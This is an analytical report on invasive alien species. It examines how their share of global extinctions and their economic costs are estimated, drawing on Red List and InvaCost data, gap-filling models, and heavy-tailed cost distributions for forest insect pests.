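An EICAT grade records the worst harm a species has caused anywhere, so a species graded Major can be harmless in most of the places it occupies. The yellow crazy ant and the big-headed ant have eliminated native species in some regions, but Clarke and McGeoch found only Minor effects in others. The gypsy moth has harmed some native species, left others unaffected and benefited others, depending on the place.

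Severe harm looks more common when each species is rated by its worst recorded impact, because a single severe result then determines the rating, however many mild ones there are. Clarke and McGeoch graded 587 pieces of evidence on insects, and 28 of them (5 per cent) were Major. But at least 13 of the 125 insect species with evidence (10 per cent) were linked to severe harm.

For some groups, the harm depends heavily on location. According to Bacher and colleagues, 9.2 per cent of impact reports from islands describe a local extinction, compared with 4.0 per cent of those from elsewhere. A rat that eliminates birds on a remote island may do far less harm on a continent where the native birds evolved alongside similar predators. Insects don't seem to follow this pattern. Clarke and McGeoch found that 34 per cent of the insect studies reported at least a population decline, on both islands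 and mainlands.

As with harm in general, the worldwide share therefore overstates the danger to any one country. Suppose an ant has established in 50 countries and eliminated native species in five of them. It counts as a severe species in the worldwide share, though only a tenth of its invasions had a severe result. Calculating the share of invasions with severe results for all alien species would require evidence from every country each species has reached, and there are large gaps even for well-known insects. The harlequin ladybird has established in at least 45 countries, but researchers have published evidence of its environmental effects in only 14.

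## How much of recorded extinction is due to alien species, and how few of them are responsible?

Roy and colleagues report that invasive alien species contributed to 60 per cent of recorded global extinctions of animals and plants, and were the only recorded cause in 16 per cent. A global extinction is the loss of an entire species, which is rarer and worse than a local extinction.

IPBES labels the finding "established but incomplete", which means that existing studies broadly agree but are few or address the question imprecisely. This caution is justified because the 60 per cent figure is almost certainly not a share of all recorded extinctions.

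### How the Red List assigns causes

Both figures come from the IUCN Red List, a database in which hundreds of volunteer experts have assessed the extinction risk of more than 150,000 species. A species counts as extinct when searches across its historic range have failed to find it and no reasonable doubt remains that the last individual has died. Most counts of extinctions also include species that survive only in captivity.

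For each species, the assessors also record the threats it faced, using a standard classification. *Insular threat associations within taxa worldwide* (Leclerc, Courchamp and Bellard, 2018) uses 11 broad classes of threat from that scheme. Assessors can list several threats for one species. If hunters kill most of an island's parrots and rats then eat the survivors' eggs, the record will list both hunting and alien species. It will list the same two threats if the rats did nearly all the damage and hunters shot the last few birds. In both cases alien species "contributed to" the extinction. Saying they "caused" it implies that the parrots would have survived without the rats, which a list of threats can't establish.

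Official publicity has used stronger words than "contributed". IUCN called invasive species "a significant driver" in 60 per cent of documented extinctions, and in the headline of its *Media Release* (2023), IPBES said they had a "key role".

### What is the 60 per cent a share of?

Peh and Bird (2026), in *The Link Between Invasive Alien Species and Extinction*, reviewed the Red List as it stood in October 2023, a month after IPBES released its summary. They found 981 extinct species, and the records of 338 of them, or 34 per cent, mentioned alien species as a driver. That count includes the doubtful cases. Sixty per cent would be 589 species, about 250 more than they found.

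The 60 per cent probably comes from a smaller group of extinctions. In the IPBES chapter on impacts, Bacher and colleagues count 327 extinct species with alien species among the causes. In 186 of these, or 57 per cent, alien species were a significant cause, meaning that they brought about a significant decline across most of the native species' range. The chapter puts the share with a significant alien role at "nearly 60 per cent" and adds that in the remaining cases the role of alien species is unknown and most likely minor. That description fits the other 141 of the 327 well, but it would be odd for the hundreds of extinctions for which nobody has listed an alien species.

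This reading is an inference, because Bacher and colleagues don't state the denominator. The 60 per cent might instead be a share of the extinctions with a known cause. On either reading, the figure is too high to apply to all recorded extinctions. If the first reading is right, alien species were a significant cause of about a fifth of all recorded extinctions.

The 16 per cent may also be too high. Peh and Bird found that alien species were the only driver of extinction for 84 of the 981 species, or 9 per cent. They excluded any species whose record described the role of alien species as uncertain, unknown or possible. Bacher and colleagues took their 16 per cent from an earlier Red List analysis by K. G. Smith, who presumably accepted weaker evidence.

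### Earlier estimates

Biologists had argued over this share for two decades before Peh and Bird. Gurevitch and Padilla (2004), in *Are invasive species a major cause of extinctions?*, put it at about 2 per cent. Clavero and García-Berthou (2005) checked the records for each species and replied in *Invasive species are a leading cause of animal extinctions*. They could find a cause for only 170 of 680 extinct animal species. Alien species were among the causes for 91 of the 170, and the only cause for 34.

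That is 54 per cent of the 170 extinctions with a known cause, but only 13 per cent of all 680. Peh and Bird say the reanalysis raised the share from 2 to 25 per cent. The 25 per cent is probably a mistake, since it matches the share of extinct animals for which Clavero and García-Berthou found any cause (170 of 680).

*Alien species as a driver of recent extinctions* (Bellard, Cassey and Blackburn, 2016) ranked alien species second among the threats to extinct plants, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, and first for vertebrates. Blackburn, Bellard and Ricciardi (2019) compared alien with native species as drivers of extinction. *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* (Pyšek, Hulme and colleagues, 2020) reports their counts, in which alien species were a driver for 261 of 782 extinct animals and 39 of 153 extinct plants. Alien species were the most frequent cause in both groups,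 ahead of hunting, harvesting and agriculture.

| Source | Extinctions in the denominator | Alien species among the causes | Alien species the only cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clavero and García-Berthou | 170 animals with a known cause | 54% | 20% |
| Clavero and García-Berthou | All 680 extinct animals | 13% | 5% |
| Blackburn, Bellard and Ricciardi | 782 extinct animals | 33% | – |
| Blackburn, Bellard and Ricciardi | 153 extinct plants | 25% | – |
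| Peh and Bird | 981 extinct animals and plants | 34% | 9% |
| Roy and colleagues | "Recorded global extinctions" | 60% | 16% |

The most defensible estimate is that alien species contributed to a third of extinctions, because the two most recent counts agree on that figure and both divide by all recorded extinctions. The true share could be higher, since this method assumes that alien species played no part in any extinction without a known cause, which must be wrong for some of them. But the third also includes weak cases. Peh and Bird considered the role of alien species reasonably firm for only 22 per cent of extinctions, likely for another 10 per cent and possible for a further 3 per cent.

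### Did the assessors blame the right cause?

Assessors often have to judge the cause of an extinction long after it happened. Bacher and colleagues acknowledge that the Red List relies partly on expert opinion, and that clear information is scarce for extinctions before the 1950s. Peh and Bird add that biologists have followed very few populations from the arrival of an invader to extinction. An assessor who knows that rats reached an island and that its birds then disappeared may blame the rats without direct evidence.

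Habitat loss makes it even harder to identify the cause of an extinction, because the settlers who brought rats, cats and goats to an island often also cleared its forests and hunted its animals. In Peh and Bird's data, hunting, logging and other uses of wild species were the most common drivers to appear alongside alien species, followed by agriculture. Sometimes an invader kills the last members of a species that habitat loss had already made rare. The species might have survived either one alone, so which of them caused the extinction is partly a matter of definition.

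The best reply to these criticisms is evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement about a particular extinction. *Avian Extinction and Mammalian Introductions on Oceanic Islands* (Blackburn, Cassey and colleagues, 2004) provides some. Across 220 oceanic islands, native bird species were more likely to have died out where more species of introduced predatory mammal had established after European colonisation. The effect was stronger for birds found only on those islands.

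They also found that, among surviving birds, the share now under threat was not significantly related to the number of predators. They took this as a sign that the most vulnerable species had already died out. If so, a new predator on an island that already has rats and cats would do less damage than the first ones did.

The comparison shows that the link between predators and bird losses doesn't come only from assessors' habit of blaming predators. But it can't fully separate the effects of predators from those of settlement, because the islands where Europeans settled most heavily probably received the most kinds of mammal and also lost the most forest.

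Eradications come closer to an experiment, because people remove the predator and leave the rest of the island much as it was. Bacher and colleagues report that some seabird populations on subantarctic islands recovered significantly after people removed the cats, which shows that cats were holding those populations down. The recoveries are only indirect evidence about birds that died out a century earlier, but they make the usual explanation for their loss more plausible.

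Bacher and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 95 studies that compared the effect of invaders alone with the effect of invaders combined with another pressure, such as climate change. The combined effect was typically no worse, which suggests that invaders can usually do damage without another pressure. But 74 of the studies were experiments in laboratories or small enclosures, which are weak evidence of how a species with a few hundred survivors dies out.

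The cause of Australia's native mammal losses is still disputed, though many biologists blame foxes and cats. *Review of evidence that foxes and cats cause extinctions* (2025) critically assesses that claim and finds the size of the lost animals the most compelling evidence. Extinctions seem to have concentrated among mammals of the size that foxes and cats hunt, and in the dry interior, where these predators can be more common. Some studies dispute this pattern, but the review identifies no competing explanation for it. The review gives less weight to a meta-analysis which found that alien predators harm their prey more than native predators do, because that result depended on four Australian studies of poison baiting that had no data on the predators themselves.

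Peh and Bird want biologists to use structural equation models, a statistical method for separating direct from indirect effects. Such a model could estimate how much forest clearance harms a bird directly and how much it harms the bird by letting rats in. They propose the method for living species, for which biologists can collect the necessary data. That is not possible for most extinct species.

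### How few species are responsible

Bacher and colleagues attribute the 186 extinctions in which alien species played a significant role to at least 44 such species. That is about four extinctions per species, but the distribution is very uneven, with rodents and cats contributing to more than a third of the extinctions.

In *Invasive predators and global biodiversity loss* (2016), Doherty, Glen and colleagues linked 30 alien predatory mammals to the extinction of 87 birds, 45 mammals and 10 reptiles, or 58 per cent of all modern extinctions in those three groups. The same predators threaten another 596 species. Rodents and cats were a factor in 44 per cent of the extinctions. The list of 30 includes predators that have only endangered other species, so the number involved in extinctions may be smaller. These percentages have the same weakness as the others because Doherty and colleagues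 also relied on the Red List for the causes of extinction.

One snail species may have done even more damage. From the 1950s to the 1970s, people released the rosy predator snail on many Pacific islands to control another invader, the giant African land snail. The predator also ate native snails. According to Peh and Bird, it eliminated 51 species in the family Partulidae in less than ten years. Molluscs make up about half of the 84 species that alien species drove extinct without other causes, largely because of this snail. The snail's toll may be higher. Bacher and colleagues cite a re-evaluation in which Régnier and colleagues (2009) attributed at least 134 extinctions to the rosy predator snail alone, which is more than Peh and Bird's total of 84 for all alien species.

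The amphibian chytrid fungus infects frogs, toads and salamanders on several continents. Its origin is disputed, but people probably began spreading it in the 1950s through the worldwide trade in African clawed frogs for medical use. Bacher and colleagues attribute the extinction of several harlequin toad species in the mountains of Central America to the fungus, which a warming climate most likely helped. Scheele and colleagues (2019) give a much higher estimate of 90 confirmed or presumed extinctions and declines in 501 species. Lambert and colleagues (2020) objected that they could not reproduce the evidence for those numbers.

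On the Pacific island of Guam, the brown tree snake eliminated or severely reduced most of the 25 resident bird species. This is one of the most destructive invasions on record, yet Bacher and colleagues name only one bird, the Guam flycatcher, that the snake drove to global extinction.

The four invaders named so far are predators or a disease. Pyšek and colleagues conclude that alien predators are far more likely than alien competitors to cause extinctions, and the records for birds support this conclusion. *Global Patterns and Drivers of Avian Extinctions* (Szabo et al., 2012) found alien species implicated in the loss of 82 bird species and 70 subspecies. Predation played a part in 117 of these losses, habitat damage in 31, disease in 29 and competition in 6.

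Plants mostly compete with other plants and rarely eliminate them altogether. *Alien plant invasions and native plant extinctions* (2016) found no conclusive case of alien plants alone driving a native plant extinct. Alien plants contributed to the extinction of only five plants on the Red List. So most of the 39 extinct plants that Blackburn, Bellard and Ricciardi linked to alien species probably died out because of something other than alien plants, such as grazing livestock. Alien plants do harm some groups, since Peh and Bird attribute to them 9 per cent of the extinctions that alien species caused alone. That toll is low for a group that makes up about half of all established alien species, but it may rise because native plants can take centuries to die out.

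### Islands and lakes

About 90 per cent of the 186 extinctions happened on islands, as did 91 per cent of those that Peh and Bird attribute to alien species alone. Local extinctions are much less concentrated on islands, where Bacher and colleagues recorded 445 of their 1,215, or 37 per cent.

The difference comes mainly from the size of the native species' range. If foxes eliminate a bird from one valley on a continent, the species may survive in the next, but a species confined to a small island may have no other population. Many island animals also have no defence against predatory mammals.

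Lakes isolate fish in the same way. Bacher and colleagues count 8 fish species that died out mainly because of alien fish, and 37 more for which alien species were one of several causes. After people introduced the Nile perch to Lake Victoria, about 300 species of cichlid fish disappeared, according to Peh and Bird, who call this the largest recent vertebrate extinction. Most of these species can't be among the 45, so the true toll may be several times higher. Nutrient pollution and overfishing also contributed to the losses in Lake Victoria.

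In the sea, alien species have caused 282 recorded local extinctions but no recorded global ones. Marine species can often disperse between areas, which may protect them. Their disappearance is also harder to notice. *Marine conservation palaeobiology* finds only 20 extinct marine and brackish-water species on the whole Red List, most of them birds and mammals.

Invaders have caused global extinctions mostly on islands and in other isolated habitats. Only about 19 of the 186 extinctions happened elsewhere. Even the chytrid fungus, which has spread across continents, is known to have eliminated toads from isolated mountain ranges. A new insect on a continent is therefore much less likely to cause a global extinction than the worldwide toll suggests, unless it attacks a species that lives in only one small area.

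Past extinctions may also be a poor guide to future ones. Saban and Wiens (2025) analysed 912 plant and animal species that died out over the past 500 years. According to the University of Arizona's *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows*, alien species on islands caused most of these extinctions, but the most important threat today is the destruction of natural habitats. In Butler Nature's *What new extinction data reveal about the state of life on earth* (2025), Wiens warns that "past extinctions do not reflect current and future threats". One explanation, suggested by the results of Blackburn, Cassey and colleagues, is that many of the island birds that rats and cats could easily eliminate are already gone.

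### The inversion error

The 60 per cent is a share of extinctions, so it does not measure how likely a newly established alien species is to cause one. That likelihood depends on the share of alien species that cause any extinctions.

Alien species can cause a large share of extinctions even if very few of them cause any. As an extreme example, if the black rat had caused every recorded extinction, alien species would be responsible for 100 per cent of extinctions, but only one of the 37,215 established alien species (less than 0.003 per cent) would have caused any.

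With the real counts, the share of established alien species that have played a significant part in a global extinction is

44 / 37,215 ≈ 0.12%

or about one in 850. This is a fifth of the 0.6 per cent that have caused a local extinction.

The share of established alien species responsible for extinctions stays low even if the 60 per cent applies to all recorded extinctions. Sixty per cent of Peh and Bird's 981 extinctions is 589. At the same rate of about four extinctions per responsible species, about 140 alien species would be responsible, or 0.4 per cent of those established. Even if a different alien species were responsible for each of the 589 extinctions, the share would be only 1.6 per cent.

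The share could be higher if several alien species combined to cause each extinction. If three species caused each one, and none of them was involved in any other, the share would be 4.7 per cent. But the same few predators were involved in many of the extinctions, so the real share must be far lower.

Unrecorded extinctions are a more serious source of doubt. Butler Nature reports that IUCN has assessed only about 7.5 per cent of known plants and animals. If the other 92.5 per cent had suffered extinctions at the same rate, and the number of alien species responsible rose in proportion, there would be 44 / 0.075 ≈ 590 such alien species, which again gives 1.6 per cent. That is probably too high, because many of the unrecorded extinctions would have happened on the same islands and been caused by the same rats and snails.

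About 200 alien species establish each year. At the recorded rate of 0.12 per cent, roughly one new arrival every four years would eventually help to drive a native species to global extinction. At 1.6 per cent, about three a year would.

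## How large are the economic costs, and how concentrated are they in a few species?

Biological invasions cost the world at least $1.288 trillion between 1970 and 2017, or $26.8 billion a year on average. Diagne, Leroy and colleagues (2021), in *High and rising economic costs of biological invasions worldwide*, got this total by adding up published costs from the InvaCost database. The first version of InvaCost had costs for only 343 species, or 0.9 per cent of those established. The other 99 per cent may cause little economic damage, or economists may never have studied their costs.

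### How InvaCost works

Diagne, Leroy and colleagues (2020) describe the method in *InvaCost, a public database of the economic costs of biological invasions worldwide*. They searched Web of Science, Google Scholar and Google for documents that combined words like "invasive" with words like "cost". Web of Science alone returned 16,875 records, and 1,333 of them looked relevant. They kept a document only if they could read it (in English or French) and it gave at least one cost for invasive species alone. Two people checked each document, and a third settled disagreements. The first version of the database had 2,419 cost estimates from 849 sources.

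They converted every estimate to 2017 US dollars:

cost in 2017 dollars = (cost in local currency / exchange rate) × (US consumer prices in 2017 / US consumer prices in the year of the estimate)

Suppose a government estimated that a weevil did 10 million units of damage in local currency in 2000, when two units were worth one US dollar. That is $5 million in 2000 dollars. If US prices rose by 40 per cent between 2000 and 2017, the damage was $7 million in 2017 dollars.

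Researchers divide a cost estimate that covers several years evenly among those years, so a five-year eradication campaign that cost $50 million counts as $10 million in each year. Many sources don't specify which years a cost covers, and Diagne and colleagues had to fill in a start or end year for more than half of the entries in their 2021 analysis. When a cost might have recurred but the source gave no duration, they counted it for only one year.

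Each estimate is also labeled as high or low reliability. Peer-reviewed papers and official reports get "high" automatically, while other documents get it only if they explain their calculation. A "high" label therefore means that reviewers probably checked the estimate or that its method is traceable, but the estimate could still be wrong.

A second label separates observed costs, which a species has caused in the area it has invaded, from potential costs, which are predicted for later years or for places the species hasn't reached. A third label records whether a cost was extrapolated with a computer model, as 292 of the 2,419 were, or was reported or estimated from field data.

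### Why the average and the 2017 figure differ sixfold

For their 2021 total, Diagne and colleagues removed 539 potential costs, then 531 with low reliability, then a few with no known start year. That left 1,319 estimates. The costs fall very unevenly over the period:

| Period | Average recorded cost per year |
|---|---|
| 1970–1979 | $0.7 billion |
| 1980–1989 | $1.2 billion |
| 1990–1999 | $20.3 billion |
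| 2000–2009 | $83.3 billion |
| 2010–2017 | $29.2 billion |

The 2000s account for 65 per cent of the $1.288 trillion. The drop after 2010 is probably not real, because costs can take years to appear in the literature. Diagne and colleagues therefore left out the most incomplete recent years and fitted several statistical models to the rest. Their estimates for 2017 range from $46.8 billion to $162.7 billion, and their summary gives the higher figure.

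The modelled figure for the last year is six times the $26.8 billion average mainly because costs were rising. The average covers 48 years, including two decades with hardly any recorded costs. Diagne and colleagues found that costs doubled roughly every six years. At that rate, the last year's cost would be about five times the 48-year average, so growth could explain most of the gap. The rest would come from quoting the top of the range and from allowing for costs not yet published.

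Some of the growth in recorded costs may reflect increased reporting, which Diagne and colleagues say they can't separate from rising costs. They ask readers to treat their figures as orders of magnitude.

The treatment of missing dates matters even more than the choice of model. If Diagne and colleagues had assumed that every potentially recurring cost of unknown duration continued until 2017, their estimate for that year would have been $5.405 trillion, 33 times their highest published figure. That estimate is not defensible, because it assumes that none of those costs ever ended, but counting each of them for only one year surely gives too low a figure.

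### The IPBES figure of $423 billion

Roy and colleagues, in the IPBES summary, estimate that invasions cost more than $423 billion in 2019 and say that costs have at least quadrupled every decade since 1970. Because the $423 billion covers a single recent year, the right comparison is with the $162.7 billion for 2017, not with the average.

Two more years of growth explain only a little of the difference. If costs triple every decade, $162.7 billion in 2017 becomes about $203 billion in 2019, and if they quadruple, about $215 billion. The rest of the $423 billion, about half, must come from different data or modelling.

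New data are the more likely explanation, because IPBES used a later version of InvaCost and the database has grown a lot. The version in *Using species ranges and macroeconomic data to fill the gap in costs* (Soto, Courtois and colleagues, 2025) has 13,553 costs for 954 species, from sources in more than 22 languages. Those species are still only 2.6 per cent of established species.

New data probably also explain why IPBES found that costs rose fourfold per decade, while Diagne and colleagues found a threefold rise. Costs reported late fall mostly in recent years, so adding them makes the trend steeper. The two rates are closer than they sound, since a threefold rise per decade means doubling about every six years and a fourfold rise means doubling every five.

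Damage makes up 92 per cent of the IPBES figure, and management (prevention, control and eradication) makes up the other 8 per cent. Diagne and colleagues found almost the same split, with $892 billion of damage and $66 billion of management. The rest of their total was mixed or unclear. The agreement is weak confirmation because both numbers come from InvaCost. The management estimates are probably too low, as sources rarely include the salaries of the people who do the work.

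### Which species cost the most

Diagne and colleagues ranked the costliest species, or groups of species where the sources didn't separate them:

| Rank | Species or group | Number of cost estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *Aedes* mosquitoes, which spread dengue and other diseases | 208 |
| 2 | Rats and mice | 89 |
| 3 | Cats | 22 |
| 4 | Formosan termite | 9 |
| 5 | Red imported fire ant | 21 |
| 6 | Brown tree snake | 15 |
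| 7 | Boll weevil, a cotton pest | 8 |
| 8 | Gypsy moth | 20 |
| 9 | Africanised honeybee | 3 |
| 10 | New World screwworm, a fly whose maggots eat living flesh | 5 |

Their totals for broad groups limit how much of the cost these ten can account for. Only $591 billion of the $1.288 trillion is clearly attributed to plants, invertebrates or vertebrates, including about $374 billion to insects and $166 billion to vertebrates. All ten entries are insects or vertebrates, so their combined cost can't exceed $540 billion, which is 42 per cent of the full total or 91 per cent of the $591 billion. The true share is lower because other insects and vertebrates have recorded costs too.

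One species can also dominate a country's total costs. *Unveiling the hidden economic toll of biological invasions in the European Union* attributes the high costs in Romania and Hungary to common ragweed, which has invaded 36 per cent of farmland in Romania and 61 per cent in Hungary. But the study also found that researchers had assessed the costs of only 1 per cent of the invasive alien species established in the EU, so the costliest species in other countries may be one that no one has assessed.

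### Is the concentration real?

Some of this concentration comes from how researchers collect the data. When Diagne and colleagues built InvaCost, they ran extra searches for particular species, including two *Aedes* mosquitoes, to make sure the database covered them. *Aedes* ranked first, with 16 per cent of the estimates behind the total. The ten entries in the ranking together have 400 of the 1,319 estimates, or 30 per cent.

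Recorded costs also depend on location. North America accounts for about 57 per cent of the costs that belong to a single region, and 79 per cent of the recorded data come from high-income parts of North America, Oceania and Europe. The brown tree snake ranks sixth even though it is best known for invading one small island, Guam. The snake may have 15 cost estimates because Guam is a US territory, and the same damage on a poorer island might have produced none.

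But the number of estimates can't explain the whole gap between plants and invertebrates. Diagne and colleagues had about twice as many estimates for invertebrates (469) as for plants (221), yet the recorded cost of invertebrates ($416 billion) was 47 times that of plants ($8.9 billion). The average invertebrate estimate was therefore about 22 times as large. Diagne and colleagues attribute the low total for plants to missing data. The missing plants may well be costly, but a shortage of estimates alone would not make the existing ones so small. Some of the difference could come from scale, since an estimate counts as one entry whether it covers a nature reserve or a whole country.

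The Africanised honeybee ranks ninth by cost based on only three estimates, and the Formosan termite ranks fourth based on nine, so a species can rank high without much research. This suggests that a few species really are very expensive, but it also means that one bad estimate could put a species in the top ten.

Economists, like biologists, probably tend to study species that already look harmful. If they always did, the unstudied species would have low costs and the recorded concentration would be roughly right. But there are so many unstudied species that even a modest cost for each would lower the concentration. If each of the 36,900 or so established species with no recorded cost in the first version of InvaCost had done $10 million of damage over the whole period, about $200,000 a year, the total would rise by $369 billion. The top ten entries would then account for at most 33 per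 cent of it, down from 42.

I think the concentration is mostly real, but the ranking is much less trustworthy. Diagne and colleagues present the ranking as an illustration of how limited the data are.

### Filling the gaps

Soto, Courtois and co-workers tried to estimate the costs of invasive species in countries where a species is present but nobody has estimated its cost there. For 162 species with reliable national cost data, they used maps of climate, terrain and roads to predict how much of each country suits each species. They then modelled how costs vary with the suitable area and with the size of a country's economy, population and farmland.

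One of the two models estimates what a species costs in one country by scaling its known cost in another. For a weed that costs one country $10 million a year, the model would estimate $5 million a year in an invaded country with an economy half as large, assuming that costs rise in proportion to the economy. When costs are known for several countries, the model averages the results. The other model fits all the species together in a regression.

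For these 162 species, the recorded cost for 1960–2022 was $126.81 billion. Soto and colleagues estimate the total at $784.24 billion, about six times as much. The increase is largest in Asia (27-fold) and smallest in North America (about twofold). Their range for the total is $228 billion to $5,025 billion, so the sixfold increase is very uncertain. The better model of damage costs explained about half of the variation in known costs, and the models of management costs explained only about a quarter.

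The first published version of the article gave much higher costs. AFP's *Invasive plant and animal species cost trillions in global damages, study reports* (2025) reported more than $2.2 trillion since 1960, or about $35 billion a year, 17 times earlier estimates. The publisher's press release on Scimex, *The cost of some invasive species could be 16 times higher*, put the difference at "more than 1,600%". An *Author Correction* (2025) followed in October, and the corrected article gives $12.45 billion a year, so the $2.2 trillion figure is no longer reliable. The corrected article still wrongly refers to a "17-fold" discrepancy and says that costs are 518 times those in InvaCost, when they are 518 per cent higher.

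*Global extrapolation drastically increases estimated economic costs of biological invasions*, a preprint by Caetano, Angulo and colleagues, uses a machine-learning method (a random forest) to estimate damage from 1,419 species in 184 countries. Its total for 1970–2020 is $10.3 trillion. That is 13 times the corrected total from Soto and colleagues, mostly because the preprint covers almost nine times as many species.

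To include so many species, Caetano and colleagues assumed that species in the same genus harm the same parts of the economy. They checked this by comparing pairs of species in InvaCost. On average, two species in the same genus shared 66 per cent of the sectors that either affected, compared with 37 per cent for species in general. The assumption is reasonable, but it will often be wrong for a particular species.

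Both studies produce some implausible results for small economies. Caetano and colleagues estimate costs above the entire gross domestic product of Palau, the Marshall Islands and Micronesia. Soto and colleagues have the same problem with countries such as Kiribati. These countries are too small to affect the world total much, but they show that a model trained mostly on larger economies can give unrealistic estimates for very small ones.

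The two studies also disagree with the recorded costs, and with each other, about which kinds of species cost the most:

| Group | Recorded costs (Diagne and colleagues) | Gap-filled damage (Soto and colleagues) | Gap-filled damage (Caetano and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants | 2% | 31% | 70% |
| Invertebrates | 70% | 25% | 12% |
| Vertebrates | 28% | 44% | 17% |
| Fungi and microbes | – | – | 1% |

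Plants' share in the last column is high largely because 921 of the species are plants. Caetano and colleagues estimate an average cost of $7.7 billion per plant species over the whole period, compared with $14.8 billion per vertebrate species and $4.1 billion per invertebrate species.

The top species also change if we divide cost by area. Soto and colleagues rank giant hogweed as the most damaging on that measure, followed by plumeless thistle, the domestic goat, wild boar and the Formosan termite. Of these five, only the termite is also in the top ten of Diagne and colleagues.

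Neither study is good evidence on how concentrated costs are. Soto and colleagues dropped the six largest costs before fitting their models, and Caetano and colleagues dropped the highest and lowest 2.5 per cent. This is sensible when the aim is to fill gaps, because it stops a few extreme values from distorting the other predictions. But if a few species account for much of the harm, those extreme values are partly what we want to measure. Such models also tend to pull their predictions towards the average, so the gap-filled costs will look more evenly spread than the real ones.

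### The dispute over benefits

Boltovskoy and colleagues (2022) argue in *Misleading estimates of economic impacts of biological invasions* that most assessments of invasion costs are badly flawed. They object that the totals mix real damage with spending that may not reflect any damage, and include control programmes that were unnecessary or made things worse, along with other questionable costs. They also object that the totals leave out benefits, which they think most alien species bring to the economy. They would prefer to compare what happened with what would have happened without the species, and to count gains as well as losses.

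The complaints about control spending can't change the total much, because $892 billion of damage remains after excluding all management spending and every cost that Diagne and colleagues couldn't class as damage. The complaint about questionable damage costs is harder to assess, because InvaCost's reliability label doesn't indicate whether an estimate is realistic.

InvaCost deliberately leaves out the gains from using invasive species. Diagne and colleagues excluded them because they found relatively few estimates and because the database was about costs. They suggested that a "twin project" could collect estimates of the benefits. The omission matters for some of the costliest species, such as Africanised honeybees, which also make honey and pollinate crops.

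Researchers from the InvaCost group have replied in two ways. *Recent advances in availability and synthesis of the economic costs* argues that the totals are still conservative because many costs are missing, inaccessible or hard to express in money. This is true, but it doesn't show how large the missing benefits are. *Benefits do not balance costs of biological invasions* gives a better reply, which is that benefits and costs exist side by side without cancelling out. For example, when black wattle uses up a South African community's water, the tannery that profits from its bark doesn't compensate the community.

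That is a good reason to report costs separately, since a net figure would hide the people who lose. But it doesn't justify reading $1.288 trillion as how much richer the world would be without invasive species. To estimate that, we would need the comparison that Boltovskoy and colleagues propose, which nobody has made worldwide.

Cost estimates have also long been criticized for extrapolating. Around 2000, Pimentel and co-workers made the first widely cited estimate of the costs of invasions across many kinds of species. According to *The impacts of biological invasions*, later researchers judged it biased, partly because it extrapolated speculatively and its numbers were hard to trace. Diagne and colleagues avoided much of this extrapolation by removing potential costs, and got lower figures than Pimentel for the early 2000s. But they didn't filter out estimates extrapolated with a model,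 so some of those may remain among the 1,319. The gap-filling studies extrapolate by design, so this criticism fully applies to them.

### How many species could match the emerald ash borer?

The totals also limit how many species can do severe economic harm. In the 2000s, the most expensive decade on record, all recorded invasion costs averaged $83.3 billion a year. If species that each cost exactly as much as the emerald ash borer (about $850 million a year to US local governments) had caused all of it, there would have been

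83.3 / 0.85 = 98

of them, or 0.26 per cent of the 37,215 established species. With the IPBES figure of $423 billion, the limit rises to about 500 species, or 1.3 per cent.

The real number must be well below these limits, because a few species cost far more than $850 million a year and many others add to the total. Even in the much larger totals from Caetano and colleagues, the average invasive vertebrate species causes about $290 million of damage a year worldwide, and the average plant species about $150 million. Both figures are far below what the ash borer costs local governments in a single country.

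The limits could still be too low if enough damage has gone unrecorded. Both the limits and the threshold are based on gross damage, so including benefits would not change the limits. A higher cost per species or a stricter benchmark would lower them. The benchmark could be stricter because the ash borer's $850 million leaves out what homeowners pay.

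## What is the statistical distribution of harm across species, and why is its tail heavy?

A few very destructive species cause most of the harm, so the average harm per species is far greater than the harm a typical species causes. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed. The recorded costs in InvaCost look heavy-tailed, but they cover few species. Data on the insects that bore into the wood of American trees are more informative, because biologists have listed the harmless species too. The emerald ash borer alone accounts for about half of what the 71 established wood-boring species cost local governments.

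### Means, medians and two kinds of tail

Suppose ten alien species have become established in a country. Nine of them cost $1 million a year each, and the tenth costs $991 million. The mean cost is $100 million, but the median (the middle value) is only $1 million. A prediction that the next species will cost $100 million will usually be far too high, while a prediction of $1 million will usually be right but occasionally too low by a factor of about a thousand.

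Two kinds of curve often describe data like these. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the harm follows a bell curve. The gap between mean and median then depends only on σ, the standard deviation of the natural logarithm:

mean / median = e^(σ²/2)

When σ is 1, the mean is 1.6 times the median. When σ is 3, it is 90 times the median.

In a power-law distribution, the share of species that do more than *x* of harm is

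(*m* / *x*)^*a*

where *m* is the smallest harm that the curve covers and *a* sets how quickly the tail thins out. If *a* is 1, half as many species cost over $2 million as cost over $1 million, and half as many cost over $2 billion as cost over $1 billion. In the tail of a log-normal distribution, each doubling removes a larger fraction of the remaining species than the one before. Extreme harm is therefore more common under a power law, even if the two curves agree about ordinary species.

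A power law with *a* at or below 1 has no finite mean, so the average harm per species tends to keep rising as more species arrive. But a power law can describe real harm only up to some limit, because a beetle can't kill more ash trees than exist.

### How Aukema and colleagues fitted a cost curve

Aukema and colleagues fitted their cost curves for each feeding group to the number of forest insects in three damage classes. The low class contains insects with little or no noticeable effect on living trees. The high class starts at the cost of the group's benchmark pest, the worst species so far and therefore the only one in the class. The intermediate class covers everything in between.

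The table gives the results for costs to local governments, in millions of dollars a year. Each low count is the total minus the counts for the other two classes.

| Feeding group | Low / intermediate / high | Benchmark pest | Whole group | Benchmark's share | Chance that the next arrival costs at least as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borers | 56 / 14 / 1 | 850 | 1,700 | 50% | 3.4% |
| Sap feeders | 172 / 19 / 1 | 66 | 170 | 39% | 1.1% |
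| Foliage feeders | 129 / 25 / 1 | 50 | 170 | 29% | 1.4% |

For borers, experts put the boundary between low and intermediate at $1,500 a year. The intermediate class therefore runs from $1,500 to $850 million, and we can't tell from the counts where in that range the 14 species fall.

To fill in the range, Aukema and colleagues assumed that species causing low costs are more common than species causing high costs, and that no species saves money. They considered 39 families of curves and kept four that fitted these assumptions without duplicating each other: the gamma, Weibull, log-normal and power function distributions.

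They then used Bayesian model averaging, which gives each possible curve a weight instead of choosing one. A curve that would typically produce about 56 low-damage borers, 14 intermediate and 1 high gets a lot of weight, while one that would typically produce 30, 30 and 11 gets almost none. They used these weights to average the results over every setting of all four families. The chance that the next borer will do at least as much damage as the ash borer is the weighted average of each curve's share at or above $850 million.

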